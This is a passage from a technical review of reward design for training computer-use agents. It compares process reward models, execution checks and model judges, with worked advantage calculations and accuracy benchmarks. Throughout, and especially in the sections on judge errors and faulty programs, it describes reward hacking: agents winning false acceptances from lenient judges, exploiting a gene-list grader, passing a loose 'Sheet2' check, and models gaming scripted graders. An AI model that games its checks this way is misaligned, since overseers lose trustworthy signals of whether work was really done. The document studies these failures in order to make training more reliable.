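r = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × k

where p is the weighted average concentration of all entities, and k is 1 for a key step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task has two equally important entities, the column at 0.9 and "Sheet2", which doesn't exist yet, at 0. Then p is 0.45, and a step earns 0.18, or 0.78 if it is a key step.

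The first term rewards the agent for having the right things on the screen, which is weak evidence of progress. When Hao and colleagues used concentrations alone, failed attempts earned an average step reward of 0.62, and the trained agent solved 56.0% of tasks. With the full method, the figures were 0.41 and 60.3%.

### Results beyond the first OSWorld runs

*ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses step judgments less directly. After each action, an analyser model compares the screenshots from before and after it, judges the step and writes advice on what to do and avoid. The training code calculates how this advice would have changed the probability of each token in the agent's response. These changes become an extra training signal alongside GRPO's outcome advantage. A gate gives less weight to changes that conflict with the judgment of the step.

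The table compares the three methods with outcome-only training, in percent. OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of OSWorld.

| Method and agent | Test | Untrained | Outcome only | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | AndroidWorld | 18.1 | 26.7 | 31.0 |
| ADMIRE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| StainFlow, Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld | 48.3 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
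| ComputerSD, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | OSWorld-Verified | 33.8 | 37.9 | 39.8 |
| ComputerSD, EvoCUA-8B | OSWorld-Verified | 41.3 | 43.8 | 47.9 |

Most of these gains are small. ADMIRE's lead over outcome-only training is five tasks for each agent. On the tasks AndroidWorld classes as hard, the 7B agent reached 19.0% (four tasks) with ADMIRE and 9.5% (two tasks) with the outcome reward alone. But step scores helped in every row, as they did for Shang and colleagues, and this agreement is more persuasive than any single result. It still calls for some caution because each team was testing its own method. The step scores also drew on models larger than the agents, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed down from those models.

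The quality of the step scores matters. Zheng and colleagues also trained a 7B agent with GPT-4o's yes-or-no judgment of each step, and it reached 36.2%, below the 39.7% for the outcome reward alone. Hao and colleagues compared four sources of step scores, including simplified versions of other teams' methods. All four beat the outcome reward alone, with results from 56.0% to 62.3%. Their training and test tasks came from the same templates, so the agents were tested on new versions of familiar tasks.

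Du and colleagues provide better evidence on unfamiliar tasks. They left Chrome tasks and tasks involving several applications out of training, then tested on 139 of them. Outcome-only training slightly lowered success on these tasks, from 23.0% to 21.6% for the Qwen agent and from 31.6% to 30.2% for EvoCUA, while ComputerSD raised it to 27.5% and 35.4%. For the Qwen agent, ComputerSD's overall lead over outcome-only training came entirely from these held-out tasks. On the applications used in training, the agent did slightly worse with ComputerSD, at 47.5% against 48.2%.

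The analyser slowed training from 370 attempts per hour to about 210, but the Qwen agent needed only about 56% as many attempts to match the final result of outcome-only training, and EvoCUA about 22%. At those speeds, the Qwen agent saved almost no time, while EvoCUA took roughly two fifths as long.

### When a wrong step score outweighs the outcome

With α at 0.5, the outcome term is usually larger than the step term in a group that contains both successes and failures. For a single step, which term is larger depends partly on how many attempts succeeded. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that in a group with s successes and f failures, the outcome advantage is +√(f/s) for a success and −√(s/f) for a failure. A step score reverses the direction of the update if A_step has the opposite sign to the outcome advantage and is more than twice as large.

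| Successes out of eight | A_step that makes a success's step negative | A_step that makes a failure's step positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −5.29 | above +0.76 |
| 2 | below −3.46 | above +1.15 |
| 4 | below −2.00 | above +2.00 |
| 7 | below −0.76 | above +5.29 |

Suppose step rewards average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A step reward of 1 gives an A_step of +2.00, and a step reward of 0 gives −1.33. A step with a reward of 1 in a failed attempt has a positive combined advantage when three or fewer of the eight attempts succeed. A step with a reward of 0 in a successful attempt has a negative combined advantage when six or seven succeed.

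Designers often want these reversals, for instance when a step in a failed attempt was correct. But a mistaken score can cause the same reversal. In one attempt that Shang and colleagues analyse, the task was to open the latest email in a folder. The PRM ranked 3/1/2024 as later than 12/1/2024 and gave the click on the wrong email an action score of 1.0. If the subgoal group had also scored 1.0 and two of eight attempts had succeeded, the wrong click would have had an advantage of −0.58 + 1.00 = +0.42.

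The agent could still learn to open the right email, because both successful attempts opened it. Even if the PRM scored the right click 0, that click's advantage would be 1.73 − 0.67 = +1.07, well above +0.42. In any mixed group, the outcome advantages of a success and a failure differ by at least 2. With α at 0.5, a step in a failed attempt can therefore have a higher advantage than a step in a successful one only if its step reward is more than four standard deviations higher. Since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.25.

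This protection covers only mistakes that change whether the task succeeds. If two actions lead to success equally often, the outcome reward doesn't distinguish them, and the step scores alone determine which one training favours. That can be useful. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark with more than 67,000 human judgments of single steps, argues that stronger agents may reach the correct final state by undesirable means, which a final check cannot detect. An accurate PRM could penalise those means, but an inaccurate one could reward a pointless detour as long as the task still gets done. None of these step rewards is potential-based, so their form doesn't prevent this.

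The weight of the step scores therefore matters. In ADMIRE, a step in a failed attempt can earn a milestone reward of at most 1.5. With λ at 0.3, this adds at most 0.45 to the total, while a correctly formatted step in a successful attempt earns at least 1. Once λ exceeds two thirds, some steps in failed attempts can earn more than steps in successful ones. Zheng and colleagues got their best AndroidWorld result with a starting weight of 0.3, and performance declined at 0.9. Hao and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.5 and found 0.5 best. For Du and colleagues, raising the weight of the extra signal from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered success from 39.8% to 35.6%, below outcome-only training. Removing the gate also lowered success, to 36.6%.

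PRPO had a much worse failure, even though its reward still included the outcome. Its formula gives step scores more influence. When two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an outcome term of +0.75, while the step term can range from −1.73 to +1.73. Ding and colleagues normally divide a solution into steps at points where the model is uncertain what to write next. When they divided it at random points instead, accuracy fell to 2.4%. The untrained model, prompted with four worked examples, had reached 49.8%.

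### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, A_outcome is zero for every step, and the combined advantage is 0.5 × A_step. The agent then trains on that group using step scores alone, so the outcome reward can't correct any mistakes in them.

Groups with no successful attempt can stay common throughout training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) trained a language model on reasoning problems, with 16 attempts at each. Nearly 45% of groups contained no success early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end. Shang and colleagues would have accepted a task for training even if the agent solved it only once in 32 attempts. At that success rate, about 78% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

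These groups are also where step scores could help most. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that such groups arise when the model has not yet produced any success for an outcome reward to reinforce.

Standardisation makes the result less reliable, however. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, and half the steps score 0.30 and the other half 0.34. The difference may be meaningless, but the steps still get advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, as if they had scored 0 and 1. Unless all the scores are identical, some steps get positive advantages no matter how bad the attempts were.

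*CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage. Under GRPO with graded rewards, a failed answer can get one merely because it was less bad than the others in its group. This objection is less convincing for single steps, since a failed attempt can contain correct ones. It applies more directly to ADMIRE, whose reward for partial progress also goes to the step that caused the attempt to fail.

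Suppose one of eight failed attempts reaches three of the four milestones and the other seven reach one. If we ignore bonuses and assume the attempts are equally long, every step in the better attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success. The weight λ = 0.3 doesn't affect this result, because all the outcomes are 0, so λ multiplies every reward in the group and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In Shang and colleagues' formula, α does not cancel, and it halves the step term.

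This effect is limited because ADMIRE has no milestones for a task, and so provides no guidance on it, until the agent has solved it at least once. The agent had done so for 83.8% of tasks by epoch 100 and 92.7% by the end of training. A PRM can score the steps from the start, even on tasks the agent has never solved.

Using step scores only in groups with at least one success would remove the problem, but it might also remove much of the benefit. When Zheng and colleagues stopped rewarding partial progress in failed attempts, performance fell more than with any other change they tested to the reward design. They also removed this reward from failed attempts in groups that had some successes, so their test doesn't show how much of the gain came from groups in which every attempt failed.

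## The case for rewarding only the outcome

When every attempt at a task fails, developers who reward only the outcome can discard those attempts and train on other tasks. They make such failures less common by collecting more attempts at each task and choosing tasks that the agent can sometimes solve. They accept losing some attempts because an outcome reward is hard to earn without doing the task.

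The easiest way to pass an execution check for the Revenue task is usually to copy the column and save the file. A PRM's approval of a click is easier to get, because the click only has to look sensible. A PRM also has thirty chances to make a mistake in a thirty-step attempt, while the check has one. A program normally returns the same verdict whenever it inspects the same file, but model judges don't always. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit in which the model judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, changed its verdict on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

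### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a language model to reason. The reward came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or a program passed its tests, and whether the response had the right format. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

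DeepSeek used no neural reward model for these tasks, either for outcomes or for steps, because it had observed that such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the pipeline. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, which no rule could measure. But it added the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

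These reasons count against all learned rewards, trajectory judges as much as PRMs, but not against step rewards that a program computes.

Later evidence supports the worry about hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when researchers used a PRM's score as the outcome reward. In another study, rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained by training against a PRM, which means much of the gain had come from wording.

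Researchers have nevertheless returned to PRMs. In PRO-CUA, He and colleagues prompted existing models instead of retraining a PRM. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses programs to compute part of the step reward. A model still judges some requirements, such as whether the agent repeatedly tried to fix an error, and an agent could satisfy that one by running the same test command several times. Programs therefore check for repeated or empty commands and give those steps −1. They never give a positive reward, so the agent can't earn reward from them.

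### How far execution checks have scaled

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained desktop agents with execution checks on thousands of virtual desktops running in parallel. Its best agent, with 9 billion parameters, solved 48.9% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 42.9% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. The comparison is uneven because the *ComputerRL* agent also had ready-made functions for operating the applications. Such functions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.2% to 26.2% without any training.

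Their results by training stage give a better idea of what the outcome reward contributed. Imitation raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 31.9%, and a first round of reinforcement learning took it to 42.0%. Progress then stalled as the agent's actions became less varied. Lai and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful attempts from different points in training, which restored some variety, and a second round reached 45.8%. The two rounds of reinforcement learning therefore added about 14 points to the score from imitation.

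A check gives one verdict per attempt, but training has to turn that verdict into an update for every step, and developers disagree on how. Suppose two of eight attempts at the Revenue task succeed in 10 steps each, and the other six fail after 30 steps each. The table compares three methods on this example.

| Method | Each step in a success | Each step in a failure | Sum over successes | Sum over failures |
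|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full advantage at every step | +1.73 | −0.58 | +34.6 | −103.9 |
| Standardise over all steps | +3.00 | −0.33 | +60.0 | −60.0 |
| Divide by the attempt's length | +0.173 | −0.019 | +3.46 | −3.46 |

*OpenWebRL* uses the first method. The failures contain 180 of the 200 steps, so their combined downward push is three times the upward push of the successes. Lai and colleagues use the second method. They give a reward of 1 to each correctly formatted action in a solved attempt and 0 to all other actions, then standardise over the 200 steps. *EvoCUA* (2026) proposes the third method, Step-Level Policy Optimization (STEPO).

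The last two methods both restore the balance. They differ only in scale in this example, but they weight steps differently when successes vary in length. STEPO gives each step of a 5-step success three times the advantage of each step of a 15-step success, which favours short solutions. It also penalises each step of a long failure less than each step of a short one. *EvoCUA* presents this as encouragement to explore, though it could also encourage an agent to pad a failing attempt. *OpenWebRL* does not divide by length, because harder tasks need longer attempts and the division would weaken what the agent learns from them.

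The experiment in *EvoCUA* doesn't settle the disagreement. STEPO clearly beat a version of GRPO, but that version trained only on the record available at the last step, which no longer included the earlier screenshots and reasoning. STEPO may have won simply because it also trained on the intermediate steps.

In *EvoCUA-1.5*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used STEPO in online training and reached 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 56.7% for the first EvoCUA agent, which learned from stored attempts. They also chose tasks by how often the agent solved them and replayed successes on difficult tasks. Both measures should reduce the number of attempts from which the agent learns nothing.

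### Generating tasks together with their checks

In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the checks for just over 32,100 tasks. People would have needed about 64,000 hours to write those checks at OSWorld's rate of two hours per task. The tasks run in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are imitation web applications that a program can inspect and reset.

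If one agent builds the solution and also writes the check, the check tends to test for the way the solution was built. For the Revenue task, it might demand the same column width as the example file. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the work:

1. A generator agent writes two scripts. One prepares the starting state, and the other produces a correct final state on a second virtual machine.
2. A discriminator agent sees the instruction and both states, but not the generator's scripts. It breaks the task into smaller criteria and writes a check that gives a score from 0 to 1.
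3. An orchestrator agent runs the check on both states and sends the work back for another round until the check tells them apart.
4. Several model votes then remove tasks that are unclear or easy to exploit. A stronger agent also attempts each task, to confirm that it is solvable and that the score follows real success.

Requiring a check to tell the starting state from the solution is a weak test by itself. A check that only looked for a sheet named "Sheet2" would pass, since the sheet is missing at the start and present in the solution, but an agent could then earn the reward by adding an empty sheet with that name. The final filter has to catch such cases, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some loose checks.

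They trained two models from the Qwen3.5 family on 10,858 of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the 35-billion-parameter model rose from 54.5% to 62.1%, and the 397-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. Both models were first trained to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller one scored only about 53% after that stage, so its gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed. On WebArena, a set of web tasks outside the training environments, the gains were 3.7 and 2.0 points.

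Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. More tasks gave a higher peak, and the largest run had not levelled off. The training reward and the test score rose together in all three runs, as one would expect if the agent was not exploiting the checks on a large scale. The largest runs used a single random seed, so they don't show how much results would vary if repeated.

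Attempts also became 33% to 45% shorter, but this may be because the agent had learned to issue multiple actions in a turn, averaging about 1.4 to 1.9. Performing the same actions at that rate would cut the number of turns by 29% to 47%. The shorter attempts therefore don't rule out the complaint that an outcome reward reinforces pointless detours in successful attempts, because the agent may have kept its detours and carried them out in fewer turns.

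*Qwen-CUA* (2026) extends this approach to about 40,000 tasks, with tens of thousands of environments running at once. Its reward comes from checks on the final state, with no separate step scores. The main agent reached 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, and a version with over a trillion parameters reached 87.6%. These were the highest scores in the paper's August 2026 comparison, which listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%.

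So a developer can build a very strong agent without step rewards. The outcome reward's contribution to the score is less clear, since Qwen-CUA also learned from human demonstrations and went through several cycles of training. In the last cycle, reinforcement learning raised its score on a held-out set of tasks from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0%. These results also don't rule out that step scores would have helped. In the previous section's direct comparisons, step scores added about two to eight points, but the agents had only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

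Longer tasks may be a harder test of the outcome-only approach. OSWorld 2.0 contains workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The larger Qwen-CUA agent fully completed 21.2% of them, with an average partial score of 53.3%. On such tasks, a yes-or-no reward would often give every attempt in a group a score of zero. The checks in *Qwen-CUA* can award partial credit for the final state, which makes the reward less sparse without using a model to judge each click.

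### A trajectory judge as the only reward

Developers can't inspect the database of a real online shop or reset it between attempts, so execution checks are rarely possible on live websites. *OpenWebRL* instead uses GPT-4.1 as a trajectory judge. The judge receives the instruction, the agent's final answer, recent screenshots and the history of actions, with a short description of what each action did. It can therefore use the results of the agent's actions, unlike the PRM in PRO-CUA.

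An attempt earns a positive reward only if the judge accepts it and the agent's responses followed the required format. Repeated formatting errors earn a negative reward, and all other attempts earn zero. The algorithm discards groups in which all attempts have the same reward. It has no KL divergence penalty, so the reward alone determines how far the agent moves from its starting model.

The agent began as a 4-billion-parameter model. After imitating 412 successful attempts, it practised about 2,200 tasks on live websites. Its main training run had 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, followed by 50 rounds with a limit of 30. The table gives success rates in percent.

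| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| With GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| With distilled judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |

Reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as judge added 16.4 points to the average, more than the 12.7 points from imitation. Reinforcement learning improved results on all three benchmarks, most of all on Online-Mind2Web.

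A typical run needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 and cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per call. If attempts averaged ten steps, scoring every step separately would take more than 400,000 calls. To avoid even the $545 cost, the researchers distilled GPT-4.1's judgments into an 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 12,500 attempts from online training, along with GPT-4.1's verdicts and reasons.

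They then compared judges on 500 other attempts from different stages of training. The distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them, more often than GPT-4o or the larger open model Qwen3-VL-32B did. But GPT-4.1 supplied the reference verdicts, so this figure measures how well the distilled judge copies GPT-4.1. If both wrongly accept an attempt, the test counts that as a correct answer.

Agents trained with the two judges had almost the same average score, although the distilled judge's agent did 5.2 points worse on WebVoyager and 4.7 points better on DeepShop. When the researchers used an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B model as the judge, the training reward rose higher but success on the test tasks was much lower, which they identify as reward hacking. Rewarding only the outcome didn't prevent it, because the agent could still make attempts that the judge wrongly accepted.

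ZeroGUI, another system from 2025, also used vision-language models to estimate rewards, and had them generate the tasks. Wang and colleagues report that, in ZeroGUI's own experiments, accepting failed attempts as successes destabilised training. *OpenWebRL* lists the reward for UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent trained with PPO, as "mixed judges". Systems trained only on outcomes therefore differ quite a lot in their exposure to hacking, depending on whether a program or a model judges the outcome.

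### When the program is wrong

Execution checks are sometimes wrong too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

Dong and colleagues concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had completed the task but the evaluator rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

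| Benchmark | Failures examined | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The overall figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the reviewers' individual estimates on the 104 shared cases ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. But *VeriCUA* (2026), which introduces a verifier that explores the software for evidence, supports the same conclusion. The verifier's verdicts contradicted OSWorld's on 57 recorded attempts, and an adjudicator agreed with the verifier on 37.

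In the audit, 8 of 57 failures on OSWorld, or 14%, were valid solutions. This share of wrong failure verdicts differs from the share of valid solutions that the checks reject. Suppose an agent passes 50% of tasks, all of them correctly, and 14% of its recorded failures are valid. The checks have then rejected valid solutions on 7% of tasks. The agent has solved 57% of tasks in total, so the checks reject about 12% of its valid solutions.

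In training, such rejections mostly waste attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts at the Revenue task are correct, but the check rejects the one that used an unusual route. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six real failures. The agent still learns to do the task, but it becomes less likely to use the unusual route. If the check rejects both correct attempts, or if the task is broken, all eight scores are zero and the agent learns nothing.

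A false acceptance is more dangerous than a false rejection because training reinforces the accepted mistake, as happened in controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction for a judge that sees only the final screenshot.

Results from other domains are broadly similar. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-writing experiment in which researchers added random errors to the reward. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. J, and so the average signal, was the same in both cases with errors. Wrong rejections still lower performance. In a study of mathematics problems, correcting the checker's wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

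Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how often checks accept bad work. *Veritas* looked for both kinds of error in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. An AI auditor read the code of 82 evaluators and wrote test answers for them. Running these answers confirmed that 27 evaluators accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

One of the 27 faulty programs shows how an agent could exploit such an error. The task was to identify genes whose activity differed between samples. The evaluator was supposed to measure precision, the share of listed genes that were correct, but it ignored any listed gene that was wrong. An agent could list every gene without lowering its precision score, and the program would reward this answer every time. Execution checks are attractive because they are consistent, but that consistency also lets an agent exploit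 their gaps reliably.

An agent must find a gap in a grader before it can exploit it, and how often agents do so varies widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks with scripted graders, where the models exploited the graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Accepting wrong solutions may also do little harm. In one study of code, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.2.

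Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks inspect only the final state, the same limitation that *OSWorld-Pro* describes. An agent could delete the Revenue spreadsheet, rebuild it from memory and earn full reward.

Stricter checks catch some incorrect work that weaker ones accept, but they can also reject more correct work. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote additional tests to repair weak graders of code, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. A stricter check can still be worth using in training if it accepts at least one correct route that the agent can find. If it accepts none, the task drops out of training.

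## How accurate the reward models are

The case for training on step scores depends on how reliably a model can tell good steps from bad ones. Researchers test this by comparing the model's verdicts with human labels. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be a very misleading measure because most of an agent's steps are fine.

### A worked case with one wrong step in ten

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 steps from an agent's attempts at office tasks, and 100 of the steps are wrong. A PRM that accepts every step is right about the other 900, so its accuracy is 90%, but it catches none of the mistakes.

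Other measures expose this. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the PRM rejects, which here is zero. Precision is the share of rejected steps that really are wrong, and specificity is the share of good steps that the PRM accepts. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Shang and colleagues report a recall of 57% and a precision of 30.9% for their own PRM on CUAStepBench, a benchmark where about one step in eleven is wrong. In our example of 900 good steps and 100 wrong ones, a PRM with the same recall and precision would reject 57 of the wrong steps. These would make up 30.9% of its rejections, so it would reject about 184 steps in all, including 127 good ones. It would accept the other 773 good steps, which gives a specificity of 86%. It would judge about 57 + 773 = 830 steps correctly, so its accuracy would be 83%.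 That is seven points below the accuracy of the PRM that accepts everything, although this PRM is clearly more useful.

It also accepts 43 of the 100 wrong steps. If training rewards every accepted step, it rewards 43% of the agent's mistakes.

### Accuracy on single steps

*CUARewardBench* avoids the imbalance by labelling only the steps that matter most. Annotators marked 346 key actions, 182 good and 164 bad, in recorded OSWorld attempts by seven agents across ten categories of software. They marked an action as good only if it advanced the task a lot and wasn't the obvious choice, and as bad only if it did real harm but looked reasonable. Because good and bad actions are almost equally common, a PRM that accepts every action scores only 53%, so accuracy is a fair measure.

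In the original October 2025 tests, the best single model reached 67.9%. Shang and colleagues later reported results for GPT-5 and for their own method, which groups an attempt's steps by subgoal before scoring them. The benchmark has two standard prompts for scoring steps, one that gives the PRM the record only up to the action in question and one that gives it the whole attempt. The table shows the results in percent.

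| PRM and input | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, record up to the action | 92.3 | 61.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5, whole attempt | 64.8 | 86.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, record up to the action | 95.1 | 36.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, whole attempt | 69.8 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, subgoal groups | 88.5 | 73.2 | 81.2 |

Changing the prompt mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. When GPT-5 sees the whole attempt, it rejects far more of the bad actions, but also more than a third of the good ones. The subgoal method beats GPT-5 by only 3.5 points, or twelve actions. It beats the same Qwen model with a standard prompt by at least ten points, which is better evidence that the grouping helps. The subgoal method still accepts 27% of the bad actions.

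A PRM can also be more reliable if it is allowed to abstain. *CUARewardBench* tested a rule that gives a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt all agree. About 82% of its acceptances and 85% of its rejections were correct, but by our calculation it gave a verdict on only about 45% of the actions.

CUAStepBench covers every step of an attempt, so it is closer to what a PRM has to score in training. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, labelled all 5,634 steps of 278 attempts, each at a different task, across 177 applications. About 500 of the steps were errors. The researchers deliberately kept attempts whose outcome their own judging system was unsure about, so scores on the benchmark are probably lower than they would be on a random sample. An expert who had no part in the labelling correctly judged whether the attempt had succeeded in 80.9% of cases.

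The SeekJudge framework had the best F1 on error steps, 45.7, when it used two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It writes a short text description of each step and looks up individual screenshots when the text isn't enough. A smaller version with 9 billion parameters reached 38.0, and the PRM of Shang and colleagues reached 40.1.

The next table converts the published precision and recall of four PRMs to our case of 1,000 steps. Its last column gives J, the share of the training signal that remains if a PRM's errors are random.

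| PRM | Wrong steps rejected, of 100 | Good steps rejected, of 900 | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 6 | 91% | 21 | 0.12 |
| SeekJudge with two large models | 43 | 45 | 90% | 46 | 0.38 |
| Subgoal groups with Qwen3.6-27B | 57 | 127 | 83% | 40 | 0.43 |
| StainFlow with Qwen3.6-27B | 89 | 703 | 29% | 20 | 0.11 |

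The PRM with the highest accuracy misses 87% of the mistakes. StainFlow, which Shang and colleagues reimplemented for this test, catches most mistakes only because it rejects most steps. A PRM that rejected every step would have an F1 of 18. StainFlow was built to pick out key steps, though, so a step that gets no credit isn't necessarily being marked as a mistake.

F1 and J rank the two best PRMs differently. SeekJudge raises fewer false alarms, which helps if a person has to review each rejected step. The subgoal method catches more mistakes, which matters more if the main worry is that training will reward them. Either PRM would lose more than half of the signal even if all its errors were random.

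The labels are part of the difficulty, because people also disagree about which steps are wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators looked for the mistaken step in 30 failed agent runs and gave exactly the same answer for only 15. The runs averaged 61 steps and may not have used a graphical interface. Judges based on GPT-6 named a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs. They also named one in 8 of 10 successful runs, and many of these were false alarms, since one annotator found a single mistake across those 10 runs and the other found none. The older models were less strict, with GPT-5.5 finding no mistake in 11 of the failed runs and o3 finding none in 13.

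*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well human annotators agreed about agents' attempts at web tasks, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 for whether an attempt had succeeded, but only 0.36 to 0.45 for how well the agent had carried it out. Human judgments of the process are therefore a less reliable basis for training or testing a reward model than judgments of the outcome.

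### Accuracy on whole attempts

A trajectory judge has an easier job in one respect, because the record shows how the attempt ended. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models in this role. They set up web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android environments with realistic files and accounts, had people write tasks, and ran agents from four model families. Three annotators labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it through the software. The benchmark contains 1,019 attempts of up to 100 steps each, and 43% of the attempts succeeded.

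Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, and GPT-5.5 was just behind. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy of about 90% as a common working standard for reward models used in training, so on this evidence the best judges were almost accurate enough for that use.

The judges did much worse on a subset of 284 hard attempts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7%, and the average judge to 52%. About 70% of these attempts were failures, so a judge that rejected all of them would also have scored 69.7%.

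Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a judge that always returns the same verdict scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 69.7% on the hard subset, but many judges scored below 60%. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8% of the successes and rejected 1.5% of the failures, so it accepted almost everything.

Sun and colleagues classified the judges' wrong verdicts and found that in two thirds of them, the judge had accepted an unfinished task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. This tendency to accept wrongly is called leniency bias. Egashira and colleagues found that wrong acceptances damage training more than wrong rejections do.

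In the Revenue task, a lenient judge might accept an attempt in which the agent pasted the column correctly but never saved the file. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists such partial completion as one type of wrong acceptance. Judges also accepted attempts that ended on a screen that looked like the right one, or that ignored a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest".

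Some judges are too strict instead. Sun and colleagues classify GPT-5.2 as too strict, and Rosset and colleagues saw the same tendency when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing judge of web attempts. The judge then wrongly accepted 10% of failed attempts, down from 45%, but wrongly rejected 44% of successful ones, up from 24%.

Judges are even worse at grading the quality of successful attempts. Annotators for *OSReward* also rated 440 successful attempts on efficiency and on how well the agent's actions fitted the intent of the task. On efficiency, the best of seven judges averaged 71.4% accuracy across the three levels, compared with 33% for guessing. On fit with the task, which had two levels, the best judge averaged 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results give some support to step scores that penalise detours, but much less evidence that judges can recognise a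 subtly inappropriate route to the right result.

These comparisons all use human labels. Comparisons with execution checks are harder to interpret, because some apparent errors by the judge are errors in the check. Wan and colleagues ran a judge based on GPT-5.5 on about 1,000 attempts that already had verdicts from execution checks. The judge's verdict differed on 71. A person who re-examined these cases, without knowing which verdict came from which source, agreed with the judge on 48.

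### Attempts to build better judges

The most accurate judges are expensive to use in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They therefore trained two smaller judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, and estimate that the same run would cost about $68 with the 9B model.

Sun and colleagues had several strong judges label the attempts and kept only those on which the judges agreed almost unanimously. This left about 85% of the attempts and nearly 100,000 training samples, each with a written explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on these samples, then used reinforcement learning on failures that the models had mistaken for successes. The table gives the results for the 9B model in percent.

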